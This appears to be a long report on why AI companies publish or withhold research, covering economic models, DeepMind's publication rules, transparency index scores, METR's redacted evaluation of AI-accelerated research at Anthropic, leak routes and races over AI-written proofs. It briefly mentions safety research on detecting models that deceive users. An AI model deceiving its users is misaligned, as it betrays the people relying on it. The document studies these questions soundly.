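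This explanation is reasonable, but the researchers didn't observe the later gains. They set the costs of openness so that their economic model matched what companies did, then calculated how much future value would make those choices sensible. If a company released its model for prestige or to damage a competitor, that motive would also show up in the estimate as future value.

A company can also attract developers with weights alone, so these motives do little to explain why it would publish a method.

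### Why followers are more open

A firm that is behind gains almost nothing from keeping its research secret, because customers can already buy something as good or better from the leader. Even a small benefit is then enough to justify publishing. The firm may also take customers from the leader by giving away what the leader sells.

OpenAI's early models fit this pattern. The company released GPT-2 openly in 2019, but it sold access to GPT-3, which was far ahead of any open model. Habibi notes that his model of the decision predicts this, although OpenAI also had much larger training runs to pay for by then. In the same model, a firm with a big lead can gain by making open-source development less efficient. Habibi connects this with large companies' calls to regulate open releases, though those companies say they are worried about danger.

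In Habibi's inverted U, firms with a middling share of the products that use language models are the most open. This prediction depends on size, and a follower can be any size, so it can conflict with the prediction that followers are more open. Alibaba, which has a large shopping and cloud business and releases its Qwen models openly, fits both. DeepSeek has few products besides its models, so on size alone it should have sold access and kept the weights private. Its lack of a lead over OpenAI better explains why it released them.

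Habibi measures a firm's lead over the best open model, but what the firm can earn from secrecy also depends on its closed competitors. DeepSeek's R1 was well ahead of other open models, but customers could already pay for o1, so DeepSeek could not have charged as if it were the only seller.

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, gave similar reasons in a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr. He argued that closed technology gives only a temporary lead, that DeepSeek loses very little by publishing, and that publishing earns respect and attracts talented people. These reasons amount to a low V and a B made up of reputation and recruitment, as we would expect for a follower, although founders also like to describe their companies as generous. If so, DeepSeek may not stay open once it is no longer a follower.

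Chinese policy may limit openness before that happens. On 16 October 2026 two ministries published a draft list of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with permission, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The draft adds 23 AI technologies and would ban outright the export of the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that serve defence or critical infrastructure.

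The draft exempts technology that companies have already made public through papers or open-source releases, and it offers simpler licensing for open-source exports, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It also doesn't cover selling access to a model through a programming interface. R1 is already public, so the draft doesn't restrict it, but a company that wanted to release a newly restricted method might have to ask permission first. If the company found that process slow, it could sell access instead, which would give outsiders the capability without the method.

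### What rivals share in a race

So far this section has treated each firm as deciding alone whether to publish. Philosophers of science have asked when competitors would agree to share research with each other, and their answers suggest which research a firm will hide.

Michael Strevens modelled a race for a single discovery in which the first group to make it gets all the credit. In an invented example of such a race, lab A would need ten months on average and lab B twenty, and each lab's chance of success is the same every month. Lab A wins two times in three, and the first discovery comes after about seven months on average. If the labs share everything and both work twice as fast, lab A still wins two times in three, but the discovery comes after little more than three months. Both labs get the result sooner, and neither has a lower chance of the credit.

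The relevant question is how likely each lab is to reach a result first, given that both would eventually reach it. Strevens showed that sharing doesn't change this likelihood if it brings both labs' success forward by the same amount of time, speeds both up by the same factor, or only makes each lab more likely to succeed eventually.

Now suppose A is ahead because it knows something B doesn't. Sharing makes A one and a half times as fast and B three times as fast. Both labs then need just under seven months on average, so A wins only half the time. A is better off not sharing, and B then has no reason to share either. Leaders of AI companies may be especially prone to withholding research, because they tend to think they are ahead or soon will be.

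Sharing is hard to sustain even when it helps both labs equally, because each would do better still by reading the other's findings and hiding its own. Strevens therefore treated sharing as a contract. In the model from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, when all N labs publish at once, each has a 1/N chance of winning, however much it contributes. But a lab that does some research outside the common pool regains a private reason to speed up.

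Remco Heesen addressed the related question of why scientists publish halfway through a project, even though this helps their competitors finish it. He argues that they do so because they get credit for each part. Suppose two equally fast scientists are working on a project with two equally hard steps. One has finished the first step and expects the other to publish as soon as possible. If she publishes now, she gets the credit for step one and has an even chance of getting the credit for step two. If she waits, she may finish both steps and get all the credit, but her rival may publish step one first. Publishing now gives her more expected credit if step one carries more than a third of the total.

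In academic science, the reward for an intermediate result is often large enough to make publishing it worthwhile. An AI company earns most of its money at the end, when it has a product to sell. If the first of two steps carries a tenth of the total reward, a scientist who has completed it can expect 55% of the total by publishing and about 73% by waiting. The model that explains why university scientists publish therefore also predicts that companies will keep their intermediate results secret.

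### Does the argument hold for safety research?

Together, these models predict that companies will hide research that affects their competitive position and share the rest. Safety research, which aims to stop AI systems from causing harm, looks like a good candidate for sharing. Telling a competitor how to detect that a model is deceiving its users should not help the competitor build a stronger model. And if an accident at one company would hurt them all, each should want the others to have this research.

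Some evidence supports this prediction. Carlini said that people at Anthropic think safety shouldn't be a competitive advantage, which matches the prediction closely. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also publish safety research, including warnings about the weaknesses of their own methods.

However, companies also withhold some safety and security research. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that much of the company's safety work was unpublished. Carlini found it hard to publish security research at DeepMind, although papers on attacking models would do little to help competitors build them.

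Part of the explanation is that safety research sometimes does give firms a competitive advantage. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, began as a safety technique but also made chatbots like ChatGPT possible. Methods for supervising models on tasks that people struggle to check could also give a developer an advantage, because a developer that can judge answers to hard questions can train its models to give better ones.

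A safety finding can also hurt a company without helping a rival technically. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had become wary of papers that might make its Gemini models look worse than competitors' on capability or safety. Strevens's model leaves out how customers and journalists react to a paper, because information in it only affects how fast a lab works. A company that reports bad behaviour in its own AI model may get worse headlines than a competitor that never tested for it, so B can be negative.

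Companies can also sell safety. In a 2025 study of self-driving cars, Sandhaus and colleagues found that companies were reluctant to share crash data partly because they saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. AI customers will similarly pay for a model that does not leak their data or delete their files. They have much less reason to pay one supplier extra for reducing a danger to the whole world, since they would get nearly all of that benefit whichever supplier they used. Commercial motives for secrecy should therefore be strongest for research on everyday reliability and weakest for research on catastrophic risks, unless that research also embarrasses the company or improves its models.

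Firms also leave some research unpublished for more mundane reasons. Writing a paper takes weeks that a team could use for its next project, and many internal results are too small to be worth the effort. Nobody outside the companies knows how much safety work goes unpublished for these reasons. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged for several leading AI companies to share safety information privately. This lets them warn each other without publicity, but it excludes academics and smaller developers, and the Forum has not published the full agreement.

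## What AI companies publish and withhold now

Outsiders cannot count the papers a company decided not to write, so researchers have counted published papers and scored companies on what they disclose about their models, and journalists have asked employees what their managers hold back.

### Counting papers

In July 2026 John Ioannidis of Stanford and colleagues posted a preprint about 317 AI start-ups worth more than a billion dollars each. They found 2,077 papers led by company authors. More than half of the firms had no such papers, and OpenAI received nearly 40% of the citations.

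Fewer than 160 firms therefore wrote all of the papers, an average of at least 13 each. Secrecy probably explains only part of the difference between these firms and the rest. A start-up that sells legal software built on another company's model may do no research worth publishing. OpenAI's share of the citations also partly reflects an earlier period, because papers collect citations for years. It published one of its best-known papers, which described GPT-3, in 2020, well before ChatGPT.

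A count of papers also misses much of what AI companies make public. OpenAI announced o1 in a blog post. DeepSeek's technical report on R1 came out eight months before the version in *Nature*, so a count limited to journals and conferences would have missed it for those eight months. A count of company-led papers leaves out joint papers whose lead author is a university researcher, and a count of start-ups' papers leaves out Google, Microsoft and Meta, which publish a great deal.

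A company can also publish many papers and still hide its most valuable method, so we need to know which papers companies hold back.

### Google DeepMind's rules

The best evidence about withheld papers comes from employees. Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* reported in February 2024 that top AI firms were asking staff to keep their achievements secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing. A year later, the Financial Times described how this worked at Google DeepMind, long one of the most open large laboratories.

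Seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the newspaper that the company had introduced stricter vetting and more bureaucracy to protect its lead, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reports that researchers needed several approvals before they could publish, and Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* adds that papers with strategic content had to wait six months. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that managers blocked other papers entirely, including those with sensitive information about the Gemini models and those that compared Gemini unfavourably with its competitors.

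These accounts all come from the same Financial Times article, so they are one piece of evidence. The article's seven sources are a decent number for a story of this kind, but they described their own experience, and nobody has published figures on how many papers DeepMind delayed or blocked.

The embargo looks a lot like the delayed publication that a firm following the rule about profit would choose. It adds at most six months to other researchers' wait for a paper, which limits the harm to them. Papers that DeepMind never releases could harm them much more, or not at all if somebody else soon has the same idea.

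One current researcher told the newspaper, "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general use now." The researcher was speaking with hindsight, because the Transformer first looked like a better way to translate between languages. A six-month embargo would also have made little difference to OpenAI, which took years to get from that paper to ChatGPT.

Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, chief executive of the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai, told The Next Web that researchers across industries would have less access to DeepMind's work. She doubted that DeepMind would now as readily release something like AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold may be a poor example, since it does not compete with chatbots and the reported restrictions fall mainly on work related to Gemini. But Google's parent company also owns a drug-discovery business, so DeepMind could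 have commercial reasons to withhold biology research too.

*Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, November 2026) describes a newer dispute at DeepMind, where employees in London were increasingly frustrated with legally binding limits on what they may say. The contested clauses restrict criticism for life, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). According to Google, people who have left the company are free of the restriction, and contracts for new hires are already different, but researchers want it to change the old contracts too.

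Clauses that ban criticism of an employer could make future publication rules harder to discover, though they do not stop rivals from learning a method. Nearly everything outsiders know about DeepMind's rules came from people who were willing to talk about their employer.

### Scoring what companies disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT, measures disclosure more systematically. It scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about their flagship foundation models, which are large models that developers can adapt to many uses. The questions cover the resources that went into each model, the model itself, and its distribution and effects. The researchers asked companies to submit reports about themselves, scored the information, and let the companies respond. Earlier editions of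 the index appeared in 2023 and 2024.

The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index was 37 out of 100 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, but only about 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95 in 2025, the index's highest score so far, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their training compute, how people use their models, and the effects of that use.

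The fall in the average score from 58 to 40 exaggerates how much companies changed. The researchers rewrote the questions in 2025, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that several now have stricter standards. The researchers also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI for the first time, and all four finished in the bottom half. The group averages in the paper imply that the other nine companies averaged about 49, so adding these four lowered the overall average by about eight points.

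The way the researchers collected information matters as well. In 2024 they relied on reports from the companies themselves, and in 2025 several companies did not submit one, so the team searched for the information. These are the companies whose scores Wan and colleagues list as having fallen:

| Company | Change in score, 2024 to 2025 | Source of the 2025 information |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | −37 | Gathered by the researchers |
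| Meta | −29 | Company's own report |
| OpenAI | −14 | Company's own report |
| Google | −6 | Company's own report |
| Anthropic | −5 | Gathered by the researchers |
| Amazon | −2 | Company's own report |

The missing report may explain much of Mistral's drop, but it does not explain much of Meta's. The obvious reason for Meta's drop is that it released its flagship Llama 4 without a technical report, as Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes. Google eventually published a technical report on Gemini 2.5, but so late that British lawmakers questioned whether the company had kept its public commitments.

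In 2024 AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, reported that it had trained its flagship model with 6 × 10²³ operations and gave a range for the electricity used. In 2025 it disclosed neither figure. This comparison is cleaner because it doesn't depend on how anyone wrote the questions. AI21 Labs was still one of the most transparent companies in the index that year, with a score of 66.

The index is a better guide to what customers, regulators and the public can find out than to what a rival could rebuild, so a high score does not mean that a company publishes its methods. Only 34 of the 100 questions concern the resources behind a model, and some of those cover energy use or the instructions given to data workers, which would not help a rival much. DeepSeek explained how it trained R1 in far more detail than OpenAI explained o1, yet DeepSeek finished in the bottom half of the index.

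According to Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), companies produced over 90% of notable AI models in 2025. They now withhold the training code, number of parameters, dataset size and training duration for several of the systems that took the most resources to build, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

A rival could not rebuild a model from the last three of these figures, but they would help it decide how to spend its money. A developer with a fixed amount of computing power has to choose between a larger model and more training data. An influential study that DeepMind published in 2022, known as Chinchilla after its model, showed that developers had been building models too large for the amount of data they used. A company that now finds a better balance can keep it secret partly by not reporting its model's size.

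### Do companies' choices reflect incentives?

Wan and colleagues conclude from the wide range of scores in the index that transparency depends mostly on how much priority each company gives it, not on industry-wide pressures. IBM's score of 95 does show that no common pressure forces every company to be secretive, but companies also face different incentives. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, which may want to know what went into a model before they rely on it. None of the three makes the most capable models, so they also have less of a lead to protect.

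The leading developers behaved more alike. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that shares safety information, scored in the middle of the index. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but have little to gain from a very high one. This fits the rule about publishing fairly well if we treat a respectable score as a small benefit that a company can get without revealing anything valuable.

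### Signs of openness

Other measurements point towards more openness. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) covers 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. About 92% reported empirical work. The researchers used a language model, checked against human judgements, to rate how well these papers documented the work, and found that documentation had improved. The conferences also published 12,026 papers in 2024, up from 1,206 in 2014.

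This helps anyone trying to reproduce a published paper, but the researchers could only examine published papers. If a company stops submitting its most sensitive work, which would probably have been vague about the details, the average remaining paper will look more open. Documentation could therefore improve across the field while the companies with the best models become more secretive.

Gnewuch, Wahle and colleagues (2025) found that the share of industry-funded papers at ten leading AI conferences grew from under 2% in 2015 to over 11% in 2020. Their data stop in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, so they cover the period before companies had their strongest reason to stop publishing. Companies can also fund university researchers, whose papers reveal little about the companies' own methods.

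Programmers are sharing more code and models than ever. GitHub hosted 5.6 million AI projects in 2025, and uploads to Hugging Face had tripled since 2023, according to the AI Index. Many large companies release the weights of strong models, some of which perform nearly as well as the best closed models.

Even these companies rarely say exactly what they trained on. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases against the standard of the Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition of open source. None included the account of training data that the standard requires. The report also describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. So a complete release is possible, at least for an organisation that has no product to protect and is willing to let everyone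 inspect its data.

### Results without the means

A company can also publish a lot of valuable research without releasing the model that produced it. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Retraction Watch (October 2026) reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* that they contained solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. OpenAI withdrew the three preprints because of a sign error.

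OpenAI's release of 700 AI-generated maths papers was very open from a mathematician's point of view. A proof contains everything a skilled reader needs to check it, and about 45% of the papers came with code that lets a computer check the proof, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). Other people can build on a theorem without knowing how anyone found it. But Hugo Duminil-Copin, a winner of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, warned that the release could disrupt research and discourage young scholars, according to IBTimes UK's *Fields Medallist Says OpenAI's 700 AI-Generated Maths Papers Have 'Annihilated' His Research* (2026).

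Rival developers learned much less, because a proof does not reveal how to train a model that can write it. They could see that a model was capable of this work and roughly how often it succeeded. Zvi Mowshowitz (October 2026) reported in *New Math from OpenAI* that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The model solved or made progress on about one in eleven. The use of single prompts suggests that the ability came from the model and its training, not from elaborate guidance by mathematicians.

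OpenAI had little to lose by publishing the proofs, which advertise the model and barely reduce its commercial value. Few customers will pay for a theorem about prime numbers, but many may pay for a model that can reason well enough to prove one. The release was one of the largest by any AI company in number of papers, but it revealed only about as much about how to build the capability as the announcement of o1 did.

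### What outside evaluators may print

Outside evaluators test companies' models and sometimes see data that the public cannot, so they can confirm a result without revealing the method behind it. But only some of the companies in the transparency index let outsiders test their models before release, and a company that grants access can ask for something in return. In October 2026, Reuters reported on disputes over what outside evaluators may publish.

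METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined internal data at Anthropic to assess whether AI was speeding up the company's own research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the increase to AI's help with the research.

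Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it thought that publishing it could accelerate other developers. Readers therefore know METR's conclusion but have to trust its judgement of the evidence, which is still much better than having only Anthropic's account. In a separate review, METR said that Anthropic's risk report from August had understated the acceleration.

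Evaluation of this kind can help governments and the public hold companies to account, but it does not help university laboratories or smaller developers use the research. If the redacted evidence included lessons about how to speed up AI research, an outside evaluator cannot share them without defeating the purpose of Anthropic's redactions.

### Separating the motives

A company may withhold research to protect its profits or reputation, because it worries about danger or attackers, or because it hasn't got round to writing a paper. These reasons lead to different behaviour, so we can sometimes tell them apart.

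| Motive | What a company would hold back | Behaviour that points to this motive |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | Methods that help rivals build the same thing | It publishes once rivals have caught up |
| Safety | Anything that makes dangerous capabilities easier to obtain | It also limits its own sales of the capability |
| Security | Flaws that attackers could exploit | It publishes once someone has fixed the flaw |
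| Embarrassment | Results that make its models look bad | It publishes flattering results of the same kind |
| Cost of writing up | Minor results and failed experiments | It shares them readily when somebody asks |

OpenAI provides examples of the first two. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model that could write fairly convincing text, and held back the full version for nine months because people might misuse it. It described the design in a paper but withheld the weights, as we would expect from a company worried about misuse, since a spammer needs a working model, not the theory. With GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI sold access to the model and withheld the method. In its technical report, it cited both competition and safety as reasons for leaving out the model's size, data and training method. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, told The Verge that safety was not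 yet as important a reason as competition.

GPT-2 is an imperfect example of the safety motive, because withholding the model also brought OpenAI a lot of attention. But OpenAI had almost nothing to sell at the time, so profit is a weaker explanation than it is for GPT-4.

Profit and safety motives are much harder to separate in Anthropic's redactions. A company would not want to accelerate other developers whether it feared a dangerous race or wanted to stay ahead of them. Showing the evidence to METR doesn't distinguish the motives, because METR doesn't sell models and so isn't a competitor. Both motives can also be sincere. People who believe their company is more careful than its rivals will tend to think that keeping its lead makes the world safer, and outsiders can seldom check whether they would think so if the lead had no commercial value.

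DeepMind's reported rules seem intended both to protect profit and to avoid embarrassment. The six-month embargo fits the profit motive. Blocking an unflattering comparison with a competitor fits the embarrassment motive, because the comparison would not help anyone build a better model. But Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that DeepMind also held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, which would have embarrassed a rival. Managers may have wanted to avoid a public quarrel. They could also have had security concerns, since researchers who find a flaw in someone else's software usually give its maker time to fix it before publishing.

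For the 2024 edition of the transparency index, researchers asked companies to report on their own practices, and each company disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 questions. Several clarified that they had not hired people to create training data, and some revealed their training compute for the first time. Competition had not eased in the seven months since the previous edition. Companies had therefore probably left some of this information unpublished because they had not bothered to write it up, and did so once they were given a form and a deadline.

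A company's reason for not publishing also affects who is harmed. If it hides a training method, rival developers have to rediscover it. Hiding an embarrassing test result hurts its customers and safety researchers more than its rivals. And when nobody has time to write up a failed experiment, others may repeat it.

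## How unpublished methods reach other firms

Keeping a method secret delays a company's rivals but seldom stops them for good. In the rule about publishing, Ts is the number of months rivals need to get the capability when the method stays secret. In AI, that time gets shorter when researchers change jobs, when news of a result prompts rivals to work on it, when other laboratories make the same discovery, or when customers learn from the product.

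| Route | What reaches the rival | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| Job moves and conversation | The method, often with the failed attempts | Non-compete agreements, trade secret law, limits on who knows what |
| News of a result | Only that the thing can be done | Silence, which usually rules out selling it |
| Independent discovery | The same method, or another that works | Almost nothing the first firm can do |
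| Use of the product | Behaviour to imitate, and some clues to the design | Hidden reasoning, contract terms, limits on access |

### Researchers who change jobs

In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield published the first systematic study of how fast industrial secrets get out, using data from 100 American firms. Rivals generally knew of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months. If a product took three years to develop, competitors would usually have heard about it by the halfway point. Rivals generally knew in detail what a new product or process was and how it worked within about a year.

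Even a firm that knows how a product works needs time and money to copy it. In *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, Mansfield describes a study of 48 new products in chemicals, drugs, electronics and machinery. Imitators needed on average about 65% of the money and 70% of the time that the original firm had spent. For about one product in seven, copying cost at least as much as inventing, often because the inventor had know-how from long experience with similar products that patents did not reveal. For two of the unpatented products, a patent would have made copying cheaper and faster, since the firm would have had to disclose what it was keeping secret. No one had yet imitated 14 of the 48 products, so their figures are the innovating firms' estimates.

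Unpublished methods mostly reach other firms when employees change jobs, so employers use non-compete agreements, which bar employees from joining a competitor for some time after they leave. California has refused to enforce these agreements since the nineteenth century. The law professor Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that this helps explain why Silicon Valley overtook the technology firms around Boston, where employers could enforce them.

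Bruce Fallick, Charles Fleischman and James Rebitzer found in 2006 that computer workers in Silicon Valley changed employers more often than computer workers in clusters outside California. But Californians in other industries did not move unusually often, so California's refusal to enforce non-competes cannot be the whole explanation. Michigan provides a cleaner test because its legislators apparently ended the state's ban on non-competes by accident when they repealed an old antitrust statute in 1985. Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming reported in 2009 that inventors in Michigan then changed jobs about 8% less than inventors in other states that still did not enforce such agreements. The effect is modest, and neither study measured what knowledge people took to their new employers.

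OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, and California law voids most employee non-competes, so they cannot rely on them to stop most of their researchers from joining each other. Google DeepMind can use non-competes more freely in London. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that it held some researchers there to non-competes of six months, and some senior ones to a year. Because AI changes quickly, what a researcher knows may no longer be worth much to a new employer after a year.

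People are still leaving DeepMind. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports figures from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. DeepMind hired about twelve for every one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. Of those who left in the latest twelve months, 60% went to three competitors: 25% to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Specialists in language models and in models that also handle images and sound made up 19.2% of the leavers and 15.6% of the new arrivals.

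One of them was Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer and co-leader of the Gemini models, who left for OpenAI in June 2026. He presumably knows far more about how Google trains its models than OpenAI could have learned from Google's papers. Trade secret law lets him use his general skill but not Google's specific secrets, a limit that is hard to enforce when a good idea may fit into a few sentences. Nobody has measured how much knowledge the people in Zeki's data brought with them.

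Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, told Nolan that DeepMind's staff losses coincided with its tighter publication rules, and Zeki's researchers think the rules may have made the laboratory a less attractive place to work. If so, the rules made it harder for competitors to learn from DeepMind's papers but easier for them to hire its staff. But current and former staff also mentioned rivals' cash offers, shares in companies about to go public, and low morale, and we can't tell from the timing alone how much the rules contributed.

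### Conversations

Researchers can pass on what they know without changing jobs. In *The Sources of Innovation*, von Hippel (1988) explains why engineers at competing firms have reason to ask one another for help. Much of what an engineer needs to know is unpublished, and working it out alone is slow and expensive. The people most likely to have the answer work for companies that make similar products. Sceptics reply that engineers mostly share general information of little importance through such contacts.

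Buck frequently talks to staff at AI companies. Most of the researchers he knows through AI safety tell him only what their employers would approve of, but others occasionally reveal what seem to be important secrets. He often gets the best gossip about one company from friends at another, because some companies follow rumours about their competitors closely.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report for the American policy research organisation RAND, explains why it is so hard to stop methods from leaking. A company can keep a model's weights on a few guarded servers, but its methods are spread over code, documents, chat messages and the memories of everyone who works with them. A training system with tens of thousands of lines of code is fairly hard to steal, but some of the most valuable ideas are very small. Participants in a RAND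 workshop thought that an idea like the transformer's central mechanism could escape through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

The RAND researchers list 44 ways in which an outsider could get hold of a method. The 20 experts they consulted worried most about people, especially employees who accidentally reveal something at a conference or over dinner. They also judged that an amateur with $1,000 and a few days could exploit several of the other weaknesses, such as exposed passwords and careless former employees. This is good evidence that methods could leak easily, but weaker evidence that they do, because the experts were rating what attackers could achieve, and only one of them counted AI research as an area of expertise, while most of the others specialised in security.

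Companies usually protect their methods by dividing work into compartments, so that few people know any method in full. RAND describes five levels of protection, the first two of which need little more than good security habits. At the fourth, a company restricts its researchers' foreign travel, reviews their social media posts and screens them as they leave secure areas. At the fifth, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and some staff may have to live on site. Companies that go this far will do research more slowly, because AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several teams.

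A firm needs chips, data and engineers to use a leaked method, even if the leak is complete. A firm that lacks them could still sell a stolen method to one that has them.

### News that something is possible

Sometimes a rival speeds up without learning anything about the method. In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Ding (2026) analyses a case in which the rival is responding to a safety warning.

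Suppose laboratory A finds evidence that its own AI system has a dangerous ability and must decide whether to publish a warning that proves the danger but discloses nothing else. Outsiders who read the warning can protect themselves, such as by repairing vulnerable software. But dangerous abilities turn up more often in advanced projects, so laboratory B also learns that A may be ahead. B can then keep to its planned schedule or bring forward its next big investment. B gains more from hurrying if A is ahead and B can still catch up, but it gains less once the danger is confirmed, because an accident would hurt both laboratories.

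Ding illustrates this with invented figures. B gives up 6 by hurrying and gains 10 if A is advanced and nothing if it is not. B therefore hurries only if it thinks there is at least a 60% chance that A is advanced. Among laboratories that find such evidence, 70% are advanced, so if the law made all of them publish, B would hurry every time.

When warnings are voluntary, A weighs its own losses. Publishing is worth 4 to A, minus a cost of preparing the warning that varies between 0 and 12. If B hurries, A loses 3 if it is advanced, because it has a lead to lose, and only 1 if it is not. Advanced laboratories therefore keep quiet more often. B knows this and treats a warning as a weaker sign of progress. The two sides settle at a point where B is indifferent:

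- 18% of the advanced laboratories with evidence publish it, and 28% of the others do.
- Exactly 60% of the laboratories that publish are advanced.
- B hurries after 61% of warnings.

Ding's main result is that if somebody, such as a government, rewards laboratories for warning, more of them warn and B hurries more often after each warning, but the proportion of advanced laboratories among those that warn stays at 60%. Studying only the published warnings would therefore not reveal the problem. When the value of publishing rises from 4 to 7, B hurries after every warning, and accidents become more likely than if nobody could warn. A confidential channel to the people who need to protect themselves works much better. With one, B hurries after only 8% of public warnings.

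Ding offers a theory without data, and its result depends on B being able to catch up. If A's lead were out of reach, the same news would discourage B. Real warnings also tend to contain more information than those in Ding's theory. When Anthropic disclosed in April 2026 that its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software, it also published summaries of test results. Shortly afterwards, OpenAI expanded its programme for giving trusted users access to its cybersecurity tools, but that programme had been running since February. Ding accepts that public records cannot show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's plans.

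The best recent example comes from mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years mathematicians did not know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down. The question is one of the seven million-dollar Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (8 September 2026) announced a proof by an internal AI system that such a flow can break down, and a computer-checkable version of the proof.

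OpenAI had begun only a week earlier. According to its account, quoted in Willison (2026), it heard rumours on 1 September that somebody had solved two of the Millennium problems. It set its agents to work on all the open ones and a few other hard problems, and they had the Navier–Stokes proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. OpenAI used thousands of agents, according to *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy* (Conover, 2026).

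The rumours apparently grew out of the work of Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. They had made a breakthrough on 15 August after almost a year on the problem. OpenAI had its proof three weeks after that breakthrough and four days after hearing the rumours.

Ding rightly cites this as evidence that AI companies respond to signs of a rival's progress. But Ding calls it a targeted effort on Navier–Stokes, whereas OpenAI says that it tried every open Millennium problem. OpenAI also says that a sharp improvement in its internal model encouraged the attempt, so the company might have tried these problems soon without any rumour.

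Unpublished methods may also reach a firm through its own products. Buckmaster and Alpöge put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, throughout the project. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI's model had access to those sessions or had trained on them. By his account, OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, but did not answer the question about training. Howlett (2026) reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that OpenAI has denied all the allegations about the proof's origins. Whatever happened in this case, researchers who use a competitor's product for unpublished work have to trust that competitor with it.

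A theorem is also unusually easy to race for. OpenAI knew exactly what it had to prove or disprove, could check the answer by computer, and already had a capable enough model. A rumour that a competitor has found a cheaper way to train models gives a rival much less information to work with.

### Independent discovery

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic separately refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be true, takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI released its AI's refutation, with a machine-checked proof, on 26 October, according to *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) says that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm without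 human input on 16 October, ten days before OpenAI's release, so Anthropic cannot have taken the idea from that release.

Four weeks later, on 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI again released AI-written proofs, showing that VP differs from VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounted in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). The result means that computing the permanent of a square grid of numbers takes more than polynomially many additions and multiplications, while computing the closely related determinant does not. Mathematicians had wanted a proof since the late 1970s.

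The close announcement dates are not strong evidence that nothing can stay secret for more than a few days. A company with a finished proof has a strong reason to release it as soon as a competitor releases one, so announcements will cluster even when discoveries do not. Rumours could also have played a part, as they did with Navier–Stokes. People are also more likely to notice coincidences than cases in which only one company has a result.

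There are good reasons to expect firms to discover the same methods independently. Simultaneous discovery was common long before AI. In 1922, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 cases, including calculus, and argued that inventions arrive when the knowledge they need is in place. Leading AI companies now share much of that knowledge, which should make simultaneous discovery more common. They train their models on the same public mathematics, build them on descendants of the same published design, hire from the same small group of people, and work on the same famous problems.

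A method also stays secret for less time when more rivals are looking for it. Suppose each rival would take 12 months on average to find the method, with the same chance of success every month. With one rival, the secret lasts 12 months on average, but with four working separately, the first finds it after about three. Shared literature shortens each rival's search, but it can also make the secret last longer, because laboratories that all read the same papers may all overlook the same idea.

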